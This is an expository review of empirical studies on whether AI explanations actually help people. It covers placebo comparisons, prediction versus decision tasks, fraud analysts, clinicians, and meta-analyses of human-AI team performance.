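In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants saw loan applications with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. SHAP values, shown as red and blue shading, indicated which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. In an online study, 107 people rated their understanding of the model five times during the study. Another 40 people did the study with a moderator present and skipped the first stage.

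| Average rating out of 7 | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation. Ratings rose by only 0.42 points after the explanations, and some of that rise may have come from spending more time with the examples. Once participants saw their results, their average rating fell by a full point, to below where it had started.

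Participants had good reason to lower their rating. They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, when guessing would give 1.86. With a correction for guessing, this score implies that they knew the answers to about 13% of the questions. However, the test required more understanding than a middling rating implies. The researchers had defined 4 as understanding the relative importance of the facts, and someone could understand that without being able to place a risk within the right 20-point range.

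Describing the model lowered participants' ratings significantly only when a moderator was present. Participants with a moderator spent nearly 11 minutes on their descriptions, compared with under seven minutes for those online. Asking people to describe the model may therefore be a poor way to correct ratings in a crowd study, where many will write something quickly. Telling participants their scores lowered ratings in both settings. Participants in the HIVE studies also lowered their ratings after seeing their results, though only from 3.8 to 3.5.

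Neither study shows that AI explanations cause the illusion. To show that, Chromik and colleagues would have needed a group that took the same test without ever seeing the SHAP values.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in three studies that people who tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual account of the illusion, that explaining something lowers people's ratings by exposing gaps in their knowledge of it, may therefore be incomplete. People who rate their understanding of a model lower after describing it may have lost confidence in general, rather than found gaps in what they know about that model.

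### Giving the answer that seems wanted

Participants can also give high ratings because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is particularly high when the same person rates a model without an explanation and then with one, as in the study by Truss and colleagues. Someone who sees a chart, then sees it again with a helpful-looking text, can easily guess which rating is supposed to be higher. Chromik and colleagues gave another strong hint by telling participants that they were evaluating a new feature meant to explain the predictions.

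Expectations can raise ratings even when participants aren't trying to please anyone. Villa, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive AI*, compare this to the placebo effect, because people expect advanced technology to help them and may then feel that it has. Similarly, *The illusion of control* (2018) reports that people were more satisfied with their social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked.

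Assigning each person to a single group makes the purpose of a study harder to guess. Researchers can also estimate demand effects by telling some participants that they expect the explanations to help and others that they expect the explanations to get in the way. If ratings follow these hints, part of any gain in ratings is probably a demand effect. Prediction tests are less exposed to this problem because wanting to please the researcher doesn't help participants predict what the model will do.

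### Choosing a fair comparison

If people rate a model more highly with an explanation than without one, the difference has two parts:

(real − none) = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

In the nutrition study, eight more people trusted the algorithm with real explanations than with none. The placebo accounted for seven of them, so the information in the real explanations accounted for only one. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. This comparison also removes much of the demand effect, because both groups see something that looks like an explanation.

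For some questions, comparison with a group that saw no explanations is especially unfair. Eiband and colleagues asked all three groups whether the explanations in the app had made the algorithm more understandable. The group that had seen no explanations gave a median answer of 1 out of 5, which was the only sensible answer and is no evidence of how good the other groups' explanations were.

A study with a placebo group still needs a group without explanations, because a placebo can lower people's confidence in the AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people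 underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a study in which placebos raised trust when people attributed them to a human, but not when people attributed them to a machine.

Suppose people rate a system 4.0 without explanations, 3.2 with placebo explanations and 4.0 with real ones. Ratings are 0.8 points higher with real explanations than with placebos, but only because the placebos irritated people.

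A placebo can also be informative. Some of the pension placebos stated that the best age depended on lifespan, earnings-based benefits and marital status. Participants could already see these facts in a table, so they learned little. But a rejected loan applicant might learn a lot from a sentence that only named the facts a bank's model uses.

It is harder to make an uninformative picture than an uninformative sentence, because a heatmap always implies that some part of an image mattered. A random heatmap is therefore usually false rather than uninformative. The random weights in the Airbnb study have the same problem. Shymanski and colleagues don't count false explanations as placebos and consider them generally unsuitable as a baseline. If false explanations lead people to worse answers, a useless explanation will look good by comparison.

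Comparing an explanation with a placebo, even a well-made one, can't show whether the explanation is true. The bail explanation that left out race and gender would probably have scored higher on trust than any placebo, because it matched what the students wanted to hear.

The fair comparison, between real explanations and placebos, also takes many more participants than comparing real explanations with none. Suppose 20% of people trust a system when it gives no explanation, 90% when it gives a placebo and 95% when it gives a real explanation. About ten people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference between real explanations and none. Detecting the difference between real explanations and placebos would take more than 400 per group, more than any of the placebo experiments described here had.

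## Prediction tasks compared with decision tasks

Many of the tests described so far were prediction tasks, but explanations are often meant to help people make decisions. The explanation that scores best in a prediction task may not lead to the best decisions. A few researchers have checked this by testing the same explanations with more than one task.

### The same plates of food in two tasks

Buçinca and colleagues used the same 24 photographs of plates of food in two online experiments. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments either by showing four photographs of plates it treated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

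Either style of explanation could expose the AI's mistakes. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, participants could notice that the "similar" plates showed a different food. When it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon, the wrong names appeared in the list. Each participant saw 12 plates with each style, and the AI was wrong about three of each 12.

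In the prediction experiment, participants saw each plate's true fat content and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers analysed answers from 183 people. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, without seeing the true figure. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

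| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Accuracy on all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Share of participants who preferred the style | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding for oneself** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share of participants who preferred the style | 37% | 63% |

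The two styles did equally well in the prediction experiment, so a researcher who ran only that one would have had no reason to expect a 15-point gap when people made decisions and the AI was wrong. People in the prediction experiment also preferred the style that worked better for decisions, while most people in the decision experiment preferred the ingredient lists. In the decision experiment, 65% trusted the AI more with the lists, although lists left people more likely to accept its mistakes.

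The 64% figure is weak evidence of whether either style of explanation helped people predict the AI's answers. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored about 75% by assuming that the AI was always right. The experiment also had no group without explanations.

In the decision experiment, people without the AI were right 46% of the time, people with only its recommendations 68%, and people with explanations 74%. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, so even the group with explanations did no better than that.

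### Forced and optional attention

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because a prediction task forces people to engage with the explanation, while a decision task lets them choose how much effort to make. In the prediction experiment, participants rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the similar plates. People who had to work through every explanation would prefer the easier style. In the decision experiment, people who found the lists tiring could skip them and accept the recommendation. They may also have taken the more demanding style as a sign of a more competent AI.

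This account fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They didn't ask about mental effort in the decision experiment or report how long participants looked at the explanations. The prediction task also required less attention to the explanations than it seems to, since participants could rely on the stated fat content.

A third study gave the account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. The researchers expected the same preferences as in the online decision experiment, but eight participants preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to talk about the explanations made people think about them.

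If the true share preferring similar plates were 37%, as in the online decision experiment, the chance of eight or more out of 11 people preferring them would be about 2%. But graduate students in a laboratory differ from crowd workers in other ways, any of which could explain the result. The students also agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they saw similar plates, the opposite of the online result. With 11 people this may be chance, but it makes the advantage of similar plates seem less certain.

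Other experiments give better evidence that attention to explanations is partly a choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies with 731 people who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. In some conditions, explanations reduced this overreliance, a reduction that earlier studies had often failed to find.

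In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a later study led by Buçinca, designs that made people think before accepting a recommendation reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. People tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. The benefits were largest for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Both studies support the idea that people often don't engage with explanations unless they have a reason to, but neither shows that this is why prediction and decision tasks give different results. A direct test would randomly assign people to predict or decide, and make half of each group answer a question about every explanation. If engagement is the cause, people who had to answer questions before deciding should have results similar to those of people who predicted.

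### How far to trust the nutrition result

The reversal in preferences is the strongest evidence that the task mattered. Of the 183 people who predicted, 62% preferred similar plates, compared with 37% of the 65 who decided with explanations. A 25-point gap would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the researchers recruited separately for the two experiments and paid $2 for one and $5 for the other. They also asked the people who predicted which AI they would prefer if they had to judge fat content, whereas the others had just judged it.

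Besides attention, the information participants saw also changed between the tasks. In the decision experiment, they saw the AI's recommendation but not the true fat content. The tasks also differ in what participants can do with an explanation that exposes a mistake. If it shows that the AI has confused churros with fries, someone making a decision can distrust the recommendation, while someone making a prediction still has to work out which answer the confusion would lead to.

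The 15-point gap in catching errors is based on 195 answers per style, three from each of 65 people. The researchers correctly compared each person's accuracy between the two styles (F₁,₆₄ = 7.02, *p* = 0.01). The result is consistent with a true gap of about 4 to 26 points. The evidence favours similar plates, but their advantage could be small.

Some of the other comparisons treat every answer as if it came from a different person. The test of whether the AI's recommendations helped has 2,446 degrees of freedom, because 102 people gave 24 answers each. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so treating them as independent overstates how much information the experiment collected. The 26-point benefit of having recommendations is large enough to remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

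The six-point benefit of adding explanations might not be statistically significant. It comes from comparing 65 people with 19, and the published *p*-value is 0.02. If people's true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, an analysis that treated each person, rather than each answer, as one observation would give a *p*-value of about 0.09.

Buçinca and colleagues say they repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and got the same main results, but they give no numbers. No independent team appears to have repeated the two experiments. Even a perfect replication would cover only one simulated AI, one topic and two styles of explanation. It could confirm that a prediction task can mislead, but measuring how often would require testing many explanations with both tasks.

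### Other comparisons of examples with features

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports an independent test using decision tasks. Its 26 participants judged either whether people earned more than $50,000 a year or what their profession was, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 10 of the 16 cases. One type of explanation showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer. The other showed two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

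Across both tasks, when the AI was wrong, participants were right 44% of the time with examples and 21% with feature weights. Eleven participants preferred feature weights, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Of the 11 who preferred feature weights, seven had done better with examples.

The gap was large even though all of these participants were thinking aloud. Having to talk should have narrowed it if people do worse with other explanation styles only because they ignore the explanations. The examples may have contained better information. When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, participants had a clear warning that it might be wrong again, which the feature weights rarely gave them.

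The choice of examples can remove this advantage. Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than features, but they showed only examples that the model got right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people made better use of correct advice with examples than with features. It also cites a study by Morrison and colleagues in which domain experts were more easily misled when good examples accompanied a wrong recommendation. So the nutrition result doesn't show that examples generally protect people from an AI's mistakes.

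### A model that was easier to predict but harder to correct

The nutrition experiments gave the two tasks to different people, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had the same people do both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers and preregistered them, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price, so only the presentation of the model differed. Some participants saw a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used all eight facts. Half of the participants saw the model's formula, and the rest did not.

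For each of 12 apartments in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The average errors on the ten ordinary apartments were as follows:

| What participants saw | Error in predicting the model | Error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula shown | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, formula shown | $261,000 | $248,000 |
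| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula predicted the model's estimates far better than anyone else. Their prediction error was 45% smaller than that of people who saw the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. But their own price estimates were less than 1% more accurate, and they followed the model's estimates no more closely. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

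The last two apartments had unusual layouts. One, which the researchers invented, had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model's price was far too high. Seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the model. Those who saw one valued the apartment at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million for those who didn't.

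Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The figures in the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout. People's own guesses about the model, which stayed on the screen while they estimated the price, may also have anchored their estimates. Those who could see the short formula tended to guess correctly that the model's price would be high. Those who couldn't see a formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which may have led them to a better estimate of the price.

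The later experiments tested these explanations. The second, with 750 people, scaled prices down to typical American levels and got much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and showing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people weren't asked to make guesses about the model, and showing the formula again made them worse at correcting mistakes. So anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation.

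In the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also showed some participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among these participants, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that the formula distracted people, but the message also included a request to take the layout into account, which came close to telling participants what to do.

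These experiments complicate the idea that people make bad decisions because they ignore explanations. In the first two experiments, participants had to predict the model's output before giving a price, so they had a reason to study the formula. Some may have studied it so closely that they neglected the apartment's details. Studying an explanation can take attention away from the case, and a prediction task rewards only attention that helps people predict the model.

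The evidence is much stronger than in the nutrition experiments, with about 250 people per group in the first experiment and a close replication. But its scope is narrow, because the participants were lay people and the model was a formula they could work out with a calculator. Predicting the model's output may have depended more on willingness to do the arithmetic than on understanding. The results may not carry over to heatmaps or written explanations of neural networks, which don't let people calculate the answer.

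### Editing instead of predicting

A prediction task can also miss useful things people have learned. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 crowd workers studied models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the models were right nearly 90%, so participants could not do well by relying on their own judgement.

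For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its answer or change the answer. They weren't allowed to change the hotel experience it described, but they could, for example, replace "My husband and I" with "We". The model's answer and confidence updated as they typed. On 20 training reviews, most groups saw explanations after guessing. The other ten were test reviews without explanations, mixed with the training reviews so that people didn't have to remember everything until the end.

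One of the models was based on BERT. Some participants saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that adds up each word's effect as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the full review. Others saw highlights from a much simpler model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT's answers. Another group saw these highlights and the 20 words that the simple model most strongly associated with each label.

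| Explanation during training | Correct predictions of the model | Test reviews on which editing changed the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Simple model's highlights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Simple model's highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved predictions, and the results rule out a gain of more than about 4 points from the word lists. But people who had seen the lists changed the model's answer on more of the test reviews than the group without explanations did, a gain of between 11 and 27 points. The simple model's highlights alone didn't produce a statistically significant gain on the test reviews.

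Predicting the model's answer requires a participant to weigh all the words in a review against each other, while changing it may require knowing only a few words that push the model toward one answer. A participant who has learned that "my family" makes the model more likely to classify a review as fake can delete the phrase without knowing how the model will classify the whole review. Arora and colleagues therefore consider editing a more sensitive measure of understanding.

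Editing can reward shallow knowledge too. On the test reviews, about 18% of insertions contained a word from the lists, which participants had to remember. Someone can memorise such words without knowing why they work. The result is therefore good evidence that the lists taught people how to manipulate the model, but weaker evidence that people understood it.

Arora and colleagues also tested a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and showed participants the weights. Predictions again didn't improve. When editing the test reviews, participants who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by 3 points more than those who hadn't. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level, but their table gives a range from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero. The clear evidence that editing is the more sensitive test therefore comes mainly from the word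 lists for BERT.

Editing an input to change an AI's answer resembles counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both forward simulation and a version of this editing task in which people change one feature so that the AI gives a different answer. Researchers who collect only forward predictions may miss knowledge that the editing task would reveal.

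### When prediction is the goal

The case against prediction tasks is strongest when people will use the explanation to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. But some people want explanations for other reasons. For example, an auditor checking whether a bail model uses race needs to know what the model would do if only a defendant's race changed. The auditor isn't deciding whether to release anyone, so a prediction task closely resembles the auditor's job.

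Prediction tasks force participants to attend to the explanation, which is also less of a problem when the test is about auditors. A busy doctor may skip an explanation, but an auditor's job is to study the model, so a test that lets participants ignore the explanation would be less realistic.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues defend simple models whose workings people can see. Policymakers may demand to see how a model works before they allow it in court, and field workers may need rules that they can apply in their heads. The researchers also describe using the model's formula to find its weakness. They saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, so they designed an apartment to expose this. Participants who saw the same formula did worse than others at correcting the price, but their task was to value one apartment after another. They might have done much better if asked to find an apartment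 that the model would misprice.

Decision tasks also have construct validity problems. In the nutrition experiment, a participant who understood nothing and accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75%, slightly more than the average participant who saw explanations. An explanation could therefore improve decisions just by making people more willing to defer to a fairly accurate AI. Similarly, incorrect explanations led people to worse decisions in earlier experiments, but Baer and colleagues point out that the explanations may have changed how much people trusted or relied on the AI without changing what they understood about it. Baer and colleagues chose a prediction task to measure understanding itself.

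*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* connects prediction tests with the goal of knowing when a model is likely to be right and where its biases lie. In the apartment experiments, however, the people who best predicted the model on ordinary apartments were no better at noticing its mistakes on odd ones. A prediction test for auditors should therefore include inputs on which the model does something a sensible person wouldn't expect. Researchers could also ask participants whether the model's answer is reasonable, since someone can correctly predict a high price for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms without noticing that the price is absurd.

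Another reason to keep prediction tasks is that they cost less to run. Buçinca and colleagues accept this and call for cheaper tests that predict how people will perform in practice. Researchers could look for such tests by using a cheap task and a realistic one to rank the same 10 or 20 explanations, then checking whether the rankings agree. With only two explanations, as in the nutrition experiments, even a useless test would rank the better one first half the time.

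Explanations of single units often have no comparable decision task. People don't use one channel of an image classifier to approve a loan or choose a meal, so predicting the unit's activation may be the closest available test of what the explanation is for. To find out whether knowing what a unit responds to has other uses, researchers have to give people a task that depends on it, such as working out why a model makes a particular mistake.

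## Tests on professional decisions and on finding faults in models

In the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation, the people who would use an explanation do their real job with it. Researchers then don't have to ask whether a simplified task resembles the real one, but they still choose the cases, the comparison groups and the measure of success, and those choices can change the conclusion.

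### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

A large online retailer uses a model to give each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, and human analysts review the uncertain ones in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of the score helped these analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their normal work.

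In both studies, the analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then the model's score was added, and finally an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that had affected the score most, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green.

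| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analysts' options | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measures | Accuracy and time | Lost revenue and time |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |

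The next table gives the results. All columns except the first column of figures come from the second study.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
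| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the first study, the score made analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made analysts more accurate, and explanations added no further improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions drastically different from the earlier ones and describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't. Neither study therefore provides clear evidence that explanations improve accuracy beyond the score alone, and the main difference between their results is whether the score itself helped or hurt.

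### What the simplifications changed

The artificial fraud rate accounts for part of the disagreement. If only 15% of the purchases in the first study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had kept their error rates for fraudulent and for legitimate purchases, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The study's main finding, that analysts decided best without any help from the model, would not have held.

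However, the score would still have lowered accuracy, so this recalculation can't explain why the score raised accuracy in the second study. The analysts may also have behaved differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect fraud to be fairly rare may do worse when half of the purchases are fraudulent. Chance may have contributed too, since the first study had only 200 purchases in each condition without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed many things at once, so nobody can say how much each change mattered.

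Accuracy is also a strange measure of this job. At the real fraud rate, an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated how much revenue the mistakes would cost:

revenue lost = Σ(0.8 × value of each legitimate purchase declined + 3 × value of each fraud approved) / Σ(4 × value of each legitimate purchase)

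The 4 in the denominator is the sale itself plus future purchases, which they assume are worth three times as much. Declining a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because they assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). For example, if 15 of 100 purchases of $100 each are fraudulent, an analyst who declines ten legitimate purchases and approves eight frauds loses $800 + $2,400 = $3,200 out of a possible $34,000, or 9.4%.

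By this measure, LIME did worst, although it had the highest accuracy. With LIME, analysts declined fewer legitimate purchases but also caught fewer frauds, and a missed fraud costs almost four times as much as a wrongly declined sale. A company that looked only at accuracy might have chosen the explanation that cost it the most money. But no explanation changed lost revenue by a statistically significant amount compared with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the share that analysts caught has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The researchers also set some of the weights after running the experiment and talking to the analysts.

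The SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations each slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase compared with the score alone, and both differences were statistically significant at the study's lenient threshold of 0.10. The score itself saved 28 seconds per purchase, but the researchers counted ten extra minutes whenever an analyst passed a purchase to a senior colleague. Analysts did this for 2.2% of purchases with the score and 5.9% without it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

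The placebo explanations listed either random features or useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts performed about as well with these as with the real explanations, but were significantly less confident. They were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations and 24% of the time with only the score. Their confidence therefore depended on the quality of the explanation, but their decisions didn't improve.

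The order of the conditions limits this comparison. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations as the study went on. One analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense and could then work much faster. Because all three analysts worked through the same sequence, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of its position.

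### Clinicians who get good and bad advice

Medical researchers sometimes compare doctors who have an AI with explanations to doctors who have no AI. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues for making this comparison. Five anaesthesiologists got better at predicting low blood oxygen when they saw a model's predictions and explanations, but the study did not test them with the predictions alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

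A 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour compared clinicians who saw explanations of a model's advice with clinicians who did not, and deliberately included bad advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used AI models to help diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had trained others to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

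| AI advice | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps raised it by only about two. That gain wasn't statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial is therefore good evidence that these heatmaps didn't fully reverse the loss, but it can't rule out that they reversed more than half of it.

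The heatmaps for the model biased by age did contain a clue, because they highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. But a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model. A clinician still had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density could reveal the patient's age, and conclude that the model's diagnosis was unreliable. The same clinicians might have learned the model's rule in a prediction task with feedback, but in this trial they were trying to diagnose a patient.

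Written explanations can at least state a reason. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the other three got advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. Of those three, one got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one got a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and one got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

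Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (range 0.3 to 14.2). But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its answers, from 15 correct out of 20 cases to 16. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the extra correct case could account for four or five of the 7.2 points.

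Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit, but discarding the other cases could have hidden a real effect. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, still favoured the step-by-step format.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their data don't show this clearly. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the bare diagnosis, and 80% with the list of five diagnoses. The rate was perhaps highest with the list because a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. Step-by-step reasoning therefore led to much less reliance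 on bad advice than the list did, but apparently no less than the bare diagnosis did.

### When the same clinicians see both versions

Some smaller medical studies give every participant the AI's prediction first and the explanation later. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of image, rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions to 82.7% once they also saw explanations, which pointed out features that dermatologists themselves look for. The gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.013), though only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They saw the same 16 images both times, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

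In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw similar parts of training images. The last improvement wasn't significant (*p* = 0.6). However, the significance test treated the last two stages as if they involved different clinicians rather than the same ten, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

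Individual clinicians differed widely from those averages. Some did worse with explanations, and those who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between helpfulness rating and change in error was −0.74). This is one of the few cases in which ratings tracked performance. The clinicians had used the explanations in a task close to their own work before rating them, which may have made it easier to judge whether the explanations had helped. With only ten clinicians, though, the true correlation could be much weaker. Nothing the researchers measured beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

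A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with the prediction and a heatmap explaining it. Here too, the gain from adding the explanation was small and not statistically significant.

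### The average across many experiments

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself, reports a similar pattern in newer studies:

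- People with an AI did better than people without one, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results.
- People with an AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations across the 171 results that allowed this comparison.

The first figure shows how easily a useless explanation can look good when the comparison group has no AI. The second shows that people could often have done better by always deferring to the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate. Both results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts the result for a particular task.

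These comparisons don't isolate the effect of explanations, but a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues does. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites it as showing that explanations based on features or rules often give no benefit beyond the AI's predictions. The 2026 paper's own experiment had a similar result with explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. The explanations made people follow the AI more often without improving average accuracy. The increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

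Attempts to help people rely on AI only when it is right have had similarly mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in their review in which an intervention helped, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect. This count treats small and large experiments equally, and not all the interventions were explanations, but it gives little reason to expect a benefit by default.

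### Why a good explanation might still not help

A null result in one of these studies doesn't prove that the explanation was bad, because even a good explanation may not help with the task. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model was picking up the same signals as the analysts, in which case an accurate list of those signals would add nothing to what the analysts already knew. The retailer also sends analysts the purchases the model is least certain about, and these may be the hardest to explain usefully.

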